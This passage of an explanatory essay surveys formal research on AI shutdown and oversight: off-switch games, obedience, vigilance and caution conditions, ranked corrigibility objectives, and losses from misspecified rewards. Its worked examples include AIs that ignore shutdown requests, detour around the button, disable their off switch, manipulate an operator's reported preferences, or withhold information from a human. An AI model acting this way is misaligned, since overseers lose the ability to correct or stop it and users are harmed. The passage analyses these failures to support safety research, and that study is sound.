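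Carey's faulty AI is not uncertain in this way, because its formula rules out the possibility that a shutdown is better for anyone. Shutdown alignment depends on the AI's judgement being right, and a misspecified reward is a defect in that judgement.

### When the human changes their mind

Two chatbots in the table give the user 0.5, but only the honest one leaves the user in control. Suppose users learn to recognize the manipulation and start asking for what they want. The manipulative chatbot still does the opposite of what they ask, so it now stops for users who enjoy the conversation and continues for those who don't, and the average drops from 0.5 to −0.5. The honest chatbot still gives them 0.5.

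Carey and Everitt describe this difference using non-obstruction, a property Alexander Turner proposed in 2020. An AI is non-obstructive for a set of possible changes in the human's values and behaviour if E[U] ≥ E[Z] after each change, meaning that the human would do at least as well on average as if the AI shut down.

By Theorem 14, an AI is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change that preserves vigilance. A change preserves vigilance if it never turns a vigilant human into one who overlooks a needed shutdown.

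One direction follows from the proof of Proposition 6. After the change, the human is still vigilant, and the AI is still obedient because obedience covers any request, including those the human did not make before. Steps 1 to 3 of that proof then give E[U] ≥ E[Z].

For the other direction, Carey and Everitt construct a human whom a less reliable AI would harm. Suppose the AI ignores one shutdown request in 1,000 in a situation that arises one time in ten, and is otherwise worth 2 on average. The human always asks for a shutdown in that situation and loses a large amount whenever the AI ignores the request. This happens once in 10,000 runs, so a loss above about 20,000 leaves the human worse off on average. The same construction works if the human sometimes fails to ask for a needed shutdown. Obedience and vigilance must therefore hold with certainty, because the theorem places no limit on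 how much a human could lose.

Non-obstruction doesn't require caution. The AI that took over the firm's accounts passes the test because keeping it is better than switching it off. Carey and Everitt's version compares keeping the AI with switching it off partway, so the test can miss a loss the AI has already made unavoidable.

An AI that learns the human's values can fail the test too. In another of Carey and Everitt's examples, an operator has one of three preferences and reports it to an AI that uses cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The AI gains by manipulating the operator and expects this to shift the report by one place in the list, so it corrects for the shift and expects to get more than 2/3. If the report is accurate despite the manipulation, the correction makes it wrong and the operator gets −2/3. An AI that follows the report without manipulating the operator gets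 2/3 whether or not manipulation would have shifted the report, so it doesn't need to know how manipulation affects people.

### What goes wrong in Carey's losing games

In all four of Carey's games where the human loses, the obedience condition fails. The caution condition holds, because the human knows θ and the true reward and can therefore ask for a shutdown at the right time, and because a shutdown is worth 0.

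In the game without a button, the human cannot request shutdown. In the game with a shutdown request, nine in ten AIs would comply, but obedience requires all of them to. In the two losing games with a detour, the faulty AI never enters the button state. This violates obedience as Carey and Everitt define it, even if the AI would have complied at the button, because their condition concerns whether the AI actually shuts down.

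The hard-coded override without a detour meets all three conditions if the human asks when they should. So does the variant in which the detour lowers the AI's reward by 0.01. The human can gain in both. The game that gives the AI a reward of 100 for shutting down also meets the conditions, but the human gets exactly zero.

### From no loss to a gain

Carey and Everitt's guarantee is weaker than the gain that Carey looks for, and an AI that is always off meets it. The following identity shows what a strict gain requires:

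E[U] = E[Z] + the average over x of (E[U | x] − E[Z | x]).

Under the three conditions, neither term on the right-hand side can be negative. If a shutdown is worth exactly zero on average, the human gains only if there is a positive probability that continuing is better than stopping and the human lets the AI continue. The AI must therefore be able to do something useful, and the human must recognise it often enough. An overseer who always asks for a shutdown never loses with an obedient and cautious AI, but gains only what the AI earned before the request.

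The human needs an AI that accepts shutdown and also performs well when nobody requests a change, so safety research that measures only whether an AI accepts shutdown covers half of what the human needs. Hudson tested for both in simple navigation puzzles and programming tasks. Systems with the transformed goal accepted shutdown and changes to their goals, and still performed well when nobody requested a change.

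### Conditions that refer to the true utility

Carey and Everitt propose an algorithm in which the AI maximises any reward the designer likes, but may choose only among policies that satisfy the three conditions of obedience, vigilance and caution. To apply the algorithm directly, the designer needs an accurate model of the environment. The designer also needs to know the human's true utility function, since vigilance and caution both refer to it. A designer who knew that function could tell the AI to maximise it and would have much less need for supervision.

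Carey and Everitt themselves raise the objection that a corrigible AI should tolerate errors in its utility function, so an algorithm that needs the correct one is not a satisfactory solution. They accept this, but reply that the definitions give designers a precise target for methods that require less knowledge of human values.

Designers could support vigilance by having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or by training the AI to explain the consequences of its plans. Indifference methods could reduce the AI's incentive to lie, and tools for inspecting its internal workings could help detect lies. To support caution, designers could penalise actions that have large or irreversible effects. Obedience doesn't refer to human values, but the designer still has to define shutdown. Cutting the power could be dangerous if the AI runs an electricity network, and useless if it has handed its work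 to other agents.

This answer is reasonable as a research plan, but it weakens the guarantee because none of the suggested methods establishes that the conditions of Proposition 6 hold. Carey and Everitt expect existing methods to fall short in some cases because ensuring vigilance with certainty is such a strict requirement.

The objection is less serious for the human than for the designer. In Carey's games, the human knows the true reward and can be vigilant without writing it down. For example, someone can recognise that a coat is about to be boiled even if they can't state a formula for everything they value. But the designer cannot prove in advance that the human will recognise every such case.

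### Five ranked objectives

A designer could also try to secure obedience without putting the true utility into the AI. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Aran Nayebi does this by splitting the AI's reward into five parts:

1. Deference: +1 if the AI proposes an action and waits for approval, −1 if it acts or switches itself off without waiting.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
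3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything the AI tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: a penalty for changing how well the AI could pursue a range of other objectives.
5. The task: a score between −B and B.

The AI maximises a weighted sum of these scores, with the largest weight on deference and the smallest on the task. The gaps between the weights are large enough that no task score can make up for a failure to defer. For example, if B is 50 and the impact penalty is either 0 or 1, weights of 203, 103, 102, 101 and 1 satisfy the requirements. The worst total the AI can get while waiting for approval is 203 − 102 − 101 − 50 = −50. The best it can get without waiting is −203 + 102 + 50 = −51, so it always waits.

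This removes the main harm in Carey's first game. A faulty AI would propose the risky action and wait, a human with θ = 1 would refuse, and one with θ = 0 would approve. The faulty AI would then be worth an average of 1 instead of −24. The designer still has to cap the task score, because the sign error gives the risky action a score of 54, which exceeds B and breaks the guarantee with these weights. A sign error in the deference score itself would make the AI prefer to act without asking.

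An AI that waits for approval is obedient, but waiting does not ensure vigilance or caution. Nayebi assumes both, then applies Carey and Everitt's Proposition 6 to show that the human doesn't lose. Nayebi criticises Carey and Everitt's approach for needing an explicit account of human utility. Nayebi's design secures obedience without one, but its guarantee of human benefit still depends on an overseer who refuses every action worse than shutdown.

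Nayebi uses two small examples to prove that corrigibility and human benefit are logically independent (Proposition 2). In the first, a fully corrigible AI proposes an action worth −2, and the human, who approves everything, gets −2 when a shutdown would have been worth −1. In the second, the AI disables its off switch and takes an action worth, say, 0.5 when a shutdown would be worth 0, so the human gains even though nobody can correct the AI.

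The first example doesn't contradict Carey and Everitt, because it violates both the vigilance and caution conditions. The human approves an action that is worse than shutdown, and even shutdown is worth less than zero. A more attentive human would have reduced the loss to 1 but could not have avoided it.

### How much error the human can afford

Theorem 14 requires certainty because it allows unlimited losses. If no outcome is worse than −B, the human can tolerate some failures. Let p be the probability that the AI fails to wait, lies or has an avoidable impact, and let g be the human's average task utility when none of these happens. The human's expected utility is then at least

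(1 − p)g − pB,

which is zero or more if p ≤ g/(B + g). With B = 50 and g = 1, the human can tolerate a failure probability of 1/51, or about 2%.

The earlier example with tasks worth +2 and −50 gives almost the same figure. There, the AI could ignore up to 4% of shutdown requests. The human makes requests on only half of the tasks, so this amounts to failures on 2% of all tasks.

Nayebi connects p to the quality of the AI's training. Let ε be the amount by which the AI's planning falls short of the best possible, plus four times the largest error in its learned total score. Let C be 1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃, where the Δs are safety margins that grow with the gaps between the weights. The failure probability is then at most Cε, so the human doesn't lose if

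ε ≤ g/((B + g)C).

Larger weights increase the margins, but they also magnify errors in the scores they multiply. Suppose the AI plans perfectly and has learned everything exactly except the deference score, which is off by up to δ on its scale from −1 to 1. The definitions then imply that Cε is more than 8δ, whatever weights the designer chooses. To guarantee a failure probability below 2%, δ must be less than about 0.0025 in every situation. Nayebi suggests estimating deference in language models from the probability of a token that tells the model to stop, and it would be hard to show that such an estimate is always that accurate. An AI with larger errors might still be safe, but the theorem would not guarantee it.

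The result for many rounds is weaker still. In the November 2025 version of the paper, the bound on tolerable error is useful only if g ≥ B, where g is now the lowest expected task utility in any history without a failure. B is the highest possible task utility, so the condition holds only if g = B, meaning that the AI achieves the best possible result in every round. The tolerated error is then zero, because its formula is proportional to g − B. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a net benefit for any AI that makes errors.

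The difficulty arises because the proof allows shutting down at once to be worth as much as B in every round, which no AI could beat. If a shutdown is always worth zero, as in Carey's games, the argument for a single round still holds. Let g be the average utility per round in runs without a failure, weighted like the AI's rewards. The human then doesn't lose if the chance of any failure during the run is at most g/(B + g). With B = 50 and g = 1, that is again about 2%. Over 100 rounds, this means roughly one failure in 5,000 rounds, because the bound assumes that a single failure could ruin the entire run.

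The proof that failures are rare over many rounds also requires the AI to care little about the future, because each safety margin must exceed anything the AI could gain later by failing now. Nayebi requires a reward in the next round to count for less than a third of the same reward now. The required order of the weights lowers this limit to a tenth, since the four safety weights add up to more than four and a half times the smallest. For more patient AIs, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards.

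A designer also cannot check every AI for failures in advance. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible AI and environment, whether the AI will ever break the corrigibility rules, because such a program would also solve the halting problem, which no program can solve. Testing is feasible over a limited number of steps, though no number of runs could establish the certainty that Theorem 14 requires. About 150 independent runs without a failure would give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2%, provided the runs resemble the situations the AI will face.

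## Supervision that is costly, error-prone or poorly informed

Carey's game is worth 1.45 to the human when the override is hard-coded and the AI cannot bypass it. This value assumes that the override always works and that supervision does not reduce the human's payoff. Suppose instead that the override fails with probability m and that supervision reduces the human's payoff by c in every game.

The human needs the override only if the AI is faulty and θ is 1, which happens in 0.1 × 0.5 = 5% of games. They then get 0 if it works and −50 if it fails. The value of the game is therefore

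1.45 − 0.05 × 50 × m − c = 1.45 − 2.5m − c.

If supervision is free, the human breaks even at m = 1.45/2.5 = 58%. Even a switch that fails half the time leaves them with a gain of 0.20. For a loss of L instead of 50, the value is 1.45 − 0.05Lm − c, which gives these break-even failure rates:

| Loss when θ = 1 | Supervision is free | Supervision costs 1 a game |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 58% | 18% |
| 200 | 14.5% | 4.5% |
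| 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.29% | 0.09% |

A correct AI still follows an order to take the risky action at these losses, because it expects the human to correct a mistaken order in the button state.

The size of the loss, L, matters only if the override can fail. If a fraction q of AIs are faulty, the override fails with probability m, and supervision is free, the human gains as long as q × m × L is below about 3. If the loss is ten times larger, either faults or override failures must be ten times rarer to stay within the same limit. Showing that the override's failure rate is ten times lower takes about ten times as many tests without a failure.

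The human can lose on average even when the average failure rate seems low enough, if the override fails more often in games with larger potential losses. Suppose the potential loss is 50 in half of the dangerous games and 1,950 in the other half, so the average is 1,000. If the override fails 2.9% of the time in both halves, the human breaks even. If it never fails when the potential loss is 50 but fails 5.8% of the time when it is 1,950, the average failure rate is still 2.9%, but the game is worth −1.38.

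The failure rate m also includes cases where the human doesn't notice that they need to act. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed the agent's steps with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had a large effect. If the switch fails 1% of the time and the human misses one emergency in ten, m is 10.9%, and the game is worth 1.18 at a loss of 50 and −4 at a loss of 1,000. Most of these failures come from the human's inattention, so a better switch would achieve little until the human paid closer attention.

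The human can reduce the burden of supervision by watching more closely when errors are likely. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model errors that cluster because each one temporarily raises the rate of later errors. They tested this on records of coding agents and on 950 benchmark runs, and in both cases including past errors in the model improved its predictions of later ones. The analysis was exploratory, and some of the error labels were provisional. In simulations, a supervisor that switched between human control and autonomy in response to recent errors did better than one that used only human control or only autonomy.

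In Carey's override game, the human gets a similar warning when the AI ignores an order to take the safe action. If noticing this takes no effort but intervening takes a lot, the human has to make that effort in just 5% of games. The method fails when the first visible error is the disaster itself, as in Carey's game without a button.

### Many rounds and the price of a question

The original off-switch game ends after one decision, and asking the human carries no penalty. Rachel Freedman and Adam Gleave showed that changing either assumption can make an AI with the right goal disregard the human's orders or stop asking for them.

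In their 100-round example, action a is worth −1 a round and action b is worth +1, but the AI doesn't know this. It can propose an action, and the human can reply only "go ahead" or "shut down". The AI proposes a in the first round, and the human orders a shutdown. If the AI obeys, the human gets 0. If it instead does nothing for the rest of that round and proposes b in the next, the human approves and gets 1 in each of the remaining 99 rounds. Ignoring the shutdown order is therefore worth 99 to the human.

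The AI ignores the order only by staying on, and doesn't carry out the action the human rejected. If b had also been harmful, the human would have rejected it and lost only the effort of answering again. Let k be the loss from that effort, and p the probability the AI gives to b being worth +1. Proposing b is then worth 99p − k, so with k = 1 the AI ignores the order unless p is below about 1%.

Freedman and Gleave fix the example by adding a third reply, "wait", which rejects the proposal but leaves the AI on. A human who wants a different action can now choose "wait", so a shutdown order means that no action is worth trying, and the AI has no reason to ignore it. This works because the AI's model includes the possibility that a proposal is bad. But Carey's faulty AI would treat "wait" as a human error, as it does "shut down".

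Human error is also a problem over many rounds. People judge long plans less reliably than single actions, and an AI that knows they wrongly reject one good plan in ten may sometimes overrule them. If the AI asks about one small step at a time, the judgements are easier, but it has to ask many more questions. Freedman and Gleave describe a household robot that asks whether it should shut off each time it is about to pick up a mug, rinse a plate or touch a cushion. The robot would probably never do anything unwanted, but its constant questions would make it nearly useless.

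Asking a human before acting is worthwhile if the harm it prevents on average is greater than the burden of asking, k. Suppose each step of a task is worth 1, except for a 1% chance that it is worth −50. Acting without asking is worth an average of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49 a step. If the human always answers correctly and the AI skips the harmful steps, asking is worth 0.99 − k, so it is better when k is below 0.5. If the chance of harm is 0.1%, asking is better only when k is below 0.05.

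The AI makes this comparison using its own estimates, which is a problem if they are wrong. Carey's faulty AI expects no harm that a question could prevent, so it would not ask one even if the penalty for asking were only 0.01.

The burden of supervision also depends on what else needs the human's attention. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) study several agents that share access to one person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search old records for it, ask the person, or do other work that doesn't depend on it. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

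An agent with plenty of other work may do best to ask early. Suppose it has four periods of such work, and the person has a 25% chance of being available in any given period. If the agent finishes the work before asking, the task takes an average of eight periods. If it asks at once and works while it waits, the average is about 5.3. Searching doesn't save time in the same way, because the agent can't search and work in the same period.

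Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that ranks each agent's question separately is always optimal, since answering one question delays all the others. Their method estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, its cost was within 0.07% of the lowest possible on average, and 18% to 31% lower than that of three standard rules for when to ask. However, they assume that every answer and every successful search is correct, and that the agents know when they lack information. The method reduces c, but it would not make an agent with a sign error ask about that error.

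### When the human and the AI know different things

In the games so far, the human knows everything needed to judge the AI's action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes this assumption. The human and the AI each see part of the situation, and the AI then has the same three options as in the original off-switch game. Both receive the same payoff, the human is rational, and waiting carries no penalty.

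The AI can always wait without reducing the payoff if the human knows everything relevant that the AI knows, and it never needs to wait if it knows everything relevant that the human knows. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that the AI can, surprisingly, wait less often as the human learns more.

In their example, an AI has obtained some code that deletes files on the human's computer. The computer runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0 of an operating system, and the code is of type A or type B. All six combinations are equally likely. Only the AI sees the type of code. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

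| Version | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the human sees only whether the version number starts with 1 or 2, the AI does best to wait every time. The human approves the code on version 2.0 and refuses it otherwise, so the average payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

Now let the human see the full version number. If the AI still always waits, the human refuses on 1.0, where the code is worth −2 on average, and approves on 1.1 and 2.0. The payoff rises to (−2 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 7/6. But the AI can do better by running code A without asking and waiting only with code B. The human again refuses on 1.0 and approves otherwise, and the payoff is

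(1 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6 = 8/6 = 4/3.

The AI now asks half as often, although the human knows more. The outcome differs from always waiting in only one case, when the AI has code A on version 1.0. The human would have refused this code for fear that it was type B, but the AI knows it is safe.

If the payoffs are correct, the human gains from the AI's greater independence, but a mistake in them can reverse this. Suppose that running code A on version 1.0 is really worth −50 to the human, but the AI still values it at +1. An AI that always waits still gets the human 7/6, because the human refuses all code on version 1.0. The more independent AI gets them (−50 − 2 + 3 + 0 + 3 + 3)/6, or about −7.2. Compared with the more independent AI, the AI that always waits loses the human 1/6 when the payoffs are correct and saves them more than 8 when this error is present. Always waiting is therefore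 better if the probability of this error is above 1/51, or about 2%.

The AI could avoid this trade-off by telling the human which type of code it has. The human would then know everything, the AI could always wait, and the payoff would be (1 + 3 + 3 + 3)/6 = 5/3. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves its single-round results in an adapted version of this game. With the paper's ranked objectives, the human would get at least 7/6, and 5/3 if the AI also volunteered the type of code.

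Partial communication is less dependable. Garber and colleagues prove that letting the AI choose from a larger but still limited set of messages never lowers the best possible payoff, but they also construct games in which the AI goes from always waiting to almost never waiting when one message is added.

These results assume that the human and the AI coordinate perfectly, but the human may not realise that a request for approval carries information. In the file example, the human can infer from a request that the code is type B. Garber and colleagues also study a human who ignores such clues. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so even an AI that shares the human's goal may have a reason to keep the human less informed.

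### Choosing when to ask and when to watch

An overseer with limited attention has to decide when to watch, often without knowing whether the AI is about to ask for help. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models the two decisions together. At each step, an existing AI system proposes an action. The AI chooses whether to act on the proposal or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses whether to trust or oversee. The human can replace the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees. Otherwise the proposal goes ahead, so the human cannot override the AI if it chooses to act.

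Overman and Bayati prove a guarantee about this choice. If the AI switches from asking to acting in some situation and does at least as well by its own measure, the human doesn't become worse off. The proof relies on two assumptions:

- The game has a potential, a single function Φ of both players' strategies. Whenever one player alone changes strategy, that player's value changes by exactly as much as Φ.
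- Asking is a burden. Apart from Φ, the human's value has a part that depends only on the AI's strategy, and this part does not fall when the AI acts instead of asking.

When the AI switches to acting and is no worse off, Φ cannot have fallen. The human's value changes by the change in Φ plus the change in the separate part. Neither change is negative, so the human is no worse off.

Carey's sign error violates the first assumption. Take the case where θ is 1, and suppose that overseeing leads to a shutdown and that asking and overseeing are free. Each cell shows the AI's estimate of its payoff, followed by what the human actually gets:

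| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI acts | 54, −50 | 54, −50 |
| AI asks | 54, −50 | 0, 0 |

If the players start in the bottom right cell and the AI switches to acting, it gains 54 by its own estimate. The human then switches to trusting and the AI to asking, and neither player's payoff changes from their own switch. When the human switches back to overseeing, the human gains 50. The players are back where they started, so the four changes in Φ should add up to zero, but they add up to 104, which means no potential exists. The guarantee's conclusion is also false here, because the switch that gains the AI 54 lowers the human's payoff by 50.

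Overman and Bayati propose a "strict shutdown" version as one way to meet their assumptions. In it, overseeing always leads to a shutdown, asking lowers only the human's payoff, and the action is worth at least as much to the human as to the AI. In a single round, adding up the payoff changes around the table as before gives the AI's value for the action minus the human's, so a potential exists only if the two values are equal. The guarantee holds for one round even without a potential. If the human might oversee, the AI does no worse by acting without asking only when the action is worth at least 0 to it, and the action is then worth at least 0 to the human too. This simpler argument fails for the sign error, where the action is worth −50 to the human and 54 to the AI.

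They also prove weaker guarantees for players whose values differ somewhat. If the values never differ by more than δ, an AI that gains more than 2δ by acting also benefits the human. The sign error makes δ at least 104, so the AI would have to gain more than 208. It gains only 54, so this guarantee doesn't apply. The other guarantee splits each player's reward into a shared part and a private part of at most κ. Here the shared part is 2, and the private parts are +52 for the AI and −52 for the human. This limits the human's loss in a single round to 4κ = 208, which is too loose to rule out the loss of 50 that the human faces.

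### Training the decision to ask

Overman and Bayati treat their assumptions as requirements for designers to meet. The simplest way to meet them is to train both the AI's decision to ask and the human's decision to oversee on one shared reward. This reward subtracts a large penalty for each unsafe action and a small one each time the AI asks or the human oversees. It doesn't include the original system's reward, so a sign error in that reward would no longer determine whether the AI asks. Designers must instead specify correctly which actions are unsafe.

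A shared reward doesn't guarantee that the players learn to cooperate. When the AI always acts and the human always trusts it, the AI gains nothing by asking instead and the human gains nothing by overseeing instead, even if the action is unsafe. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safety is possible, there is a safe pair of strategies in which neither player can do better by switching alone to another safe strategy, but the players could still learn the unsafe pair.

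The penalties in their first experiment make this unlikely. An unsafe action is penalised by 50 and asking by 0.1, so in a single decision the AI does better by asking whenever the chance that the human oversees is above 1 in 500 (0.1/50). The AI had learned to cross a grid before the researchers put lava on its route. The human could recognise danger, but corrected the AI only by picking a random safe move. During training, the share of runs that entered the lava fell from about 15% to zero, and by the end each player intervened in about 28% of steps.

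In the other experiment, two language models played the AI and the human in tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 tasks they had not trained on, the AI asked in 99.4% of risky situations and the human player oversaw in 99.8%. In safe situations, the rates were 3.9% and 2.7%. If the lapses are independent, at least one player fails in about 0.8% of risky situations. If Carey's override game had that failure rate and supervision were free, the human would gain from supervising for any loss below about 3,600.

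Real overseers may be less reliable than a language model trained for the purpose. The researchers also wrote the risks into the reward, so the experiments show that two players can learn to coordinate when that reward is correct. The experiments provide no evidence about an AI that mistakes a harmful action for a good one.

### When the AI knows about a danger that the human can't see

Both players in the Oversight Game have full information. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives each player private knowledge. The human knows what they value, and the AI knows how good its proposal is. They share a reward, although the AI doesn't know exactly what it is. In a contextual bandit, an action affects the immediate reward but not the situation in the next round, so the single-round game can be solved exactly.

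In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show whether the shelf is sound, but the operator can't see this. On a sound shelf, the retrieval is worth 430 to the operator on average. On a damaged one, the stack topples 70% of the time, for a loss of 1,000, and the item drops 20% of the time, for a loss of 700. The average is then −840. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is damaged, so they expect

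0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49.

Asking a question lowers both players' payoffs by 100, while overseeing has no effect on them. An operator who ignores what a question implies would let the retrieval go ahead, because +49 is better than the 0 from stopping it. The robot foresees this and doesn't ask, since the question wouldn't change the operator's decision. It goes ahead even when it knows that the shelf is damaged and that the operator would want to stop the retrieval.

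The problem disappears if the operator and the robot both understand that the robot asks only when the shelf is damaged. The operator then stops the retrieval whenever the robot asks, and gets 430 on a sound shelf and −100 on a damaged one. The operator's average rises from 49 to 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271.

The robot doesn't know whether this operator would want to stop. Others might prefer to go ahead even with a damaged shelf, and a question to them would waste 100. If b is the probability that the operator would want to stop, asking about a damaged shelf pays when

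b × (840 − cost of overseeing) > cost of asking.

With these costs, b must be above 100/840, or about 12%. How often shelves are damaged doesn't matter, because the robot already knows the state of this one. It matters a lot for an operator who ignores what questions imply, because they intervene only if they think the chance of damage is above 430/1,270, or about 34%.

If overseeing costs 200 instead of nothing, the threshold rises only to about 16% for b but to about 50% for this operator. Supervision that relies on the human's own suspicions is therefore harmed most by costly inspection.

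Over several rounds with the same robot and the same hazard, the operator can learn from accidents. Toppled stacks and dropped items never happen on a sound shelf but happen in 90% of retrievals from a damaged one, so the operator discovers the damage after an average of 1.1 retrievals and an average loss of about 930. The robot can also start asking before the operator takes its questions seriously. In Tong's model, the operator ignores the first question but learns from it and stops the robot from the next round on. Asking every time beats never asking if b is above the 12% threshold divided by the discount factor, which is the weight of a reward in the next round relative to one now. With a discount factor of 0.9, b must be above about 13%.

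All of this depends on the robot recognising the danger. Suppose a sign error reverses its assessment, so that it asks about sound shelves and goes ahead on damaged ones. An operator who stops every retrieval that the robot asks about then gets 0.7 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−840) = −322 on average. The operator still gains overall if fewer than about 46% of robots have this fault, but above about 37% they would do better to let every retrieval go ahead, for an average of 49.

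## Why a misspecified reward can produce large losses

Carey sets the loss from the risky action at 50, and Tong sets the loss from a toppled stack at 1,000. Both numbers are assumptions, and they largely determine whether the overseer gains from supervising. Other researchers derive the loss from the kind of error in the reward and how effectively the AI pursues that reward.

### A reward that omits something

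*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a reward that covers only some of the goods a human cares about. The human always prefers more of each good, but the goods depend on shared resources. Once those resources are fully used, the robot can increase one good only by reducing another. It reduces the goods its reward omits, because losing them doesn't lower its score.

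Suppose a designer rewards a laundry robot for cleanliness, x, and forgets the condition of the fabric, y. Each unit of cleanliness wears away one unit of fabric, so x + y can't exceed 4. Below zero, the damage spreads to the machine and the floor. The owner's utility is

16(1 − 2⁻ˣ) + 16(1 − 2⁻ʸ),

so each extra unit of either good is worth half as much as the one before. The clothes start out dirty but in good condition, with x = 0 and y = 4.

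| Cleanliness | Fabric | Owner's gain compared with leaving the robot off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 7 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | −1 | −15.5 |
| 6 | −2 | −47 |
| 8 | −4 | −239 |

The robot's score rises all the way down the table. The owner gains at first, breaks even at x = 4, and then loses more than twice as much with each further unit.

Theorem 2 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gives conditions under which every incomplete reward has this effect. Full optimisation pushes the human below any given level of utility, however low, if:

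- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
- At least one omitted good can fall low enough.

The first condition holds for the laundry robot because neither good is ever worth more than 16, so extra cleanliness can't make up for unlimited damage. The condition would fail if the owner's utility were x + y, because cleanliness would then always make up for the lost fabric, and the robot would do no harm.

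The second condition determines the size of the loss. If the fabric can't fall below 0, the robot stops at x = 4 and the owner breaks even. If it can fall to −2, the owner loses 47. The theorem therefore implies an unlimited loss only when something the designer forgot can get worse without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example has a smaller loss. A content-recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can't add up to more than 100. If the four start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16, and the system maximises the sum of the first two, they end at about 7.07, 7.07, 0 and 0, for a total of 14.1. The loss is only 1.9 because pushing the two omitted goods below zero would use up resources instead of freeing them.

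### Revising the reward and limiting side effects

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine two remedies. One is a robot that keeps every omitted good at its starting level. If its reward values the listed goods correctly at those levels, any increase in its score is an equal increase in the human's utility, so the human can't lose. For the human to gain, the robot also needs spare resources or two listed goods that it can trade against each other. The laundry robot has neither because all cleaning wears the fabric, so it does nothing and the owner gets 0. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that making a robot preserve a large and unknown set of things is hard.

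The other remedy is regular supervision, in which the human sees the state of the world at fixed intervals and either gives the robot a new reward or switches it off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because before the next check the robot could destroy a huge amount of a good that the reward omits to slightly increase one that it includes. The best result the human can guarantee is 0, by switching the robot off immediately.

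To show that the human can gain, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it reduces omitted goods only to increase listed ones. The human then lists the goods with the highest "sensitivity", the utility gained per unit of resources spent on a good. Any increase in the robot's score then benefits the human, as long as the robot stays close to the current state. The human must update the list or stop the robot before it moves too far, so the robot's speed multiplied by the time between checks must stay below a limit.

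At the start, a little more cleanliness is worth 16 times as much to the owner as the fabric worn away to get it. At x = 2, a little more cleanliness is worth only as much as the fabric lost, so the owner should stop the robot. If the robot adds one unit of cleanliness an hour, an owner who first checks after three hours still gains 7, while one who first checks after five loses 15.5. If the robot works ten times faster, the owner has a net loss after 24 minutes instead of four hours. A more capable robot therefore needs closer supervision even if its reward is no worse.

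With three or more goods, combining the remedies gives a stronger result. At each check, the human lists the most and least sensitive goods, and the robot keeps all others constant. The human's utility then converges to the best achievable, provided returns diminish and the resource constraint has a suitable shape. But the human must be able to see the omitted goods and judge their importance, and the robot must accept every change. An AI that can refuse shutdown, as in Carey's first button game, would not meet that last condition.

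### One wrong value among many

A reward that covers everything can still be wrong. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's criticism that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider too few kinds of error, and study other kinds themselves. Their simplest model has finitely many states of the world, each with a value between 0 and 1. Training guarantees only that the AI assigns the wrong value to at most a fraction β of the states.

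Cross and colleagues call an AI's values catastrophic if optimising them ever more strongly drives the human's expected value to its minimum. If the human values some states more than others but considers none perfect, AI values with only one error can be catastrophic and still pass the training test whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states.

In the paper's example, an AI controls two railway switches. The human assigns a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 to only one train turning, 0.4 to only the other turning, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. The AI assigns the same values except that it gives the crash 1. Suppose the four states start out equally likely, and optimisation of strength k multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × the AI's value for that state), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The human's expected value is 0.50 at k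 = 0, 0.49 at k = 1, 0.26 at k = 10 and below 0.01 at k = 50. With 20 switches there are over a million states, so a test for such errors would have to rule out even one in a million.

The theorem proves that such values exist but doesn't show that training is likely to produce them. If one of the four values, picked at random, changed to a random number between 0 and 1, the AI would prefer the crash only 2.5% of the time. Catastrophe is likely only if something makes errors concentrate on bad states.

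If the AI's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most δ, the policy it ranks highest is at most 2δ worse than the best one. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an error that looks small on tested examples may be much larger for the policies that optimisation reaches. The railway AI's average error over the four states is 0.25, but its error on the state it chooses is 1.

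### How much a safe reward must contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information about the true reward a designer must supply before a very capable AI can safely maximise the resulting reward. In their model, the designer gives the AI a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes. The AI then learns how its environment works and finds the policy with the highest expected reward. True rewards lie between −1 and 1.

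They compare the AI with two baselines:

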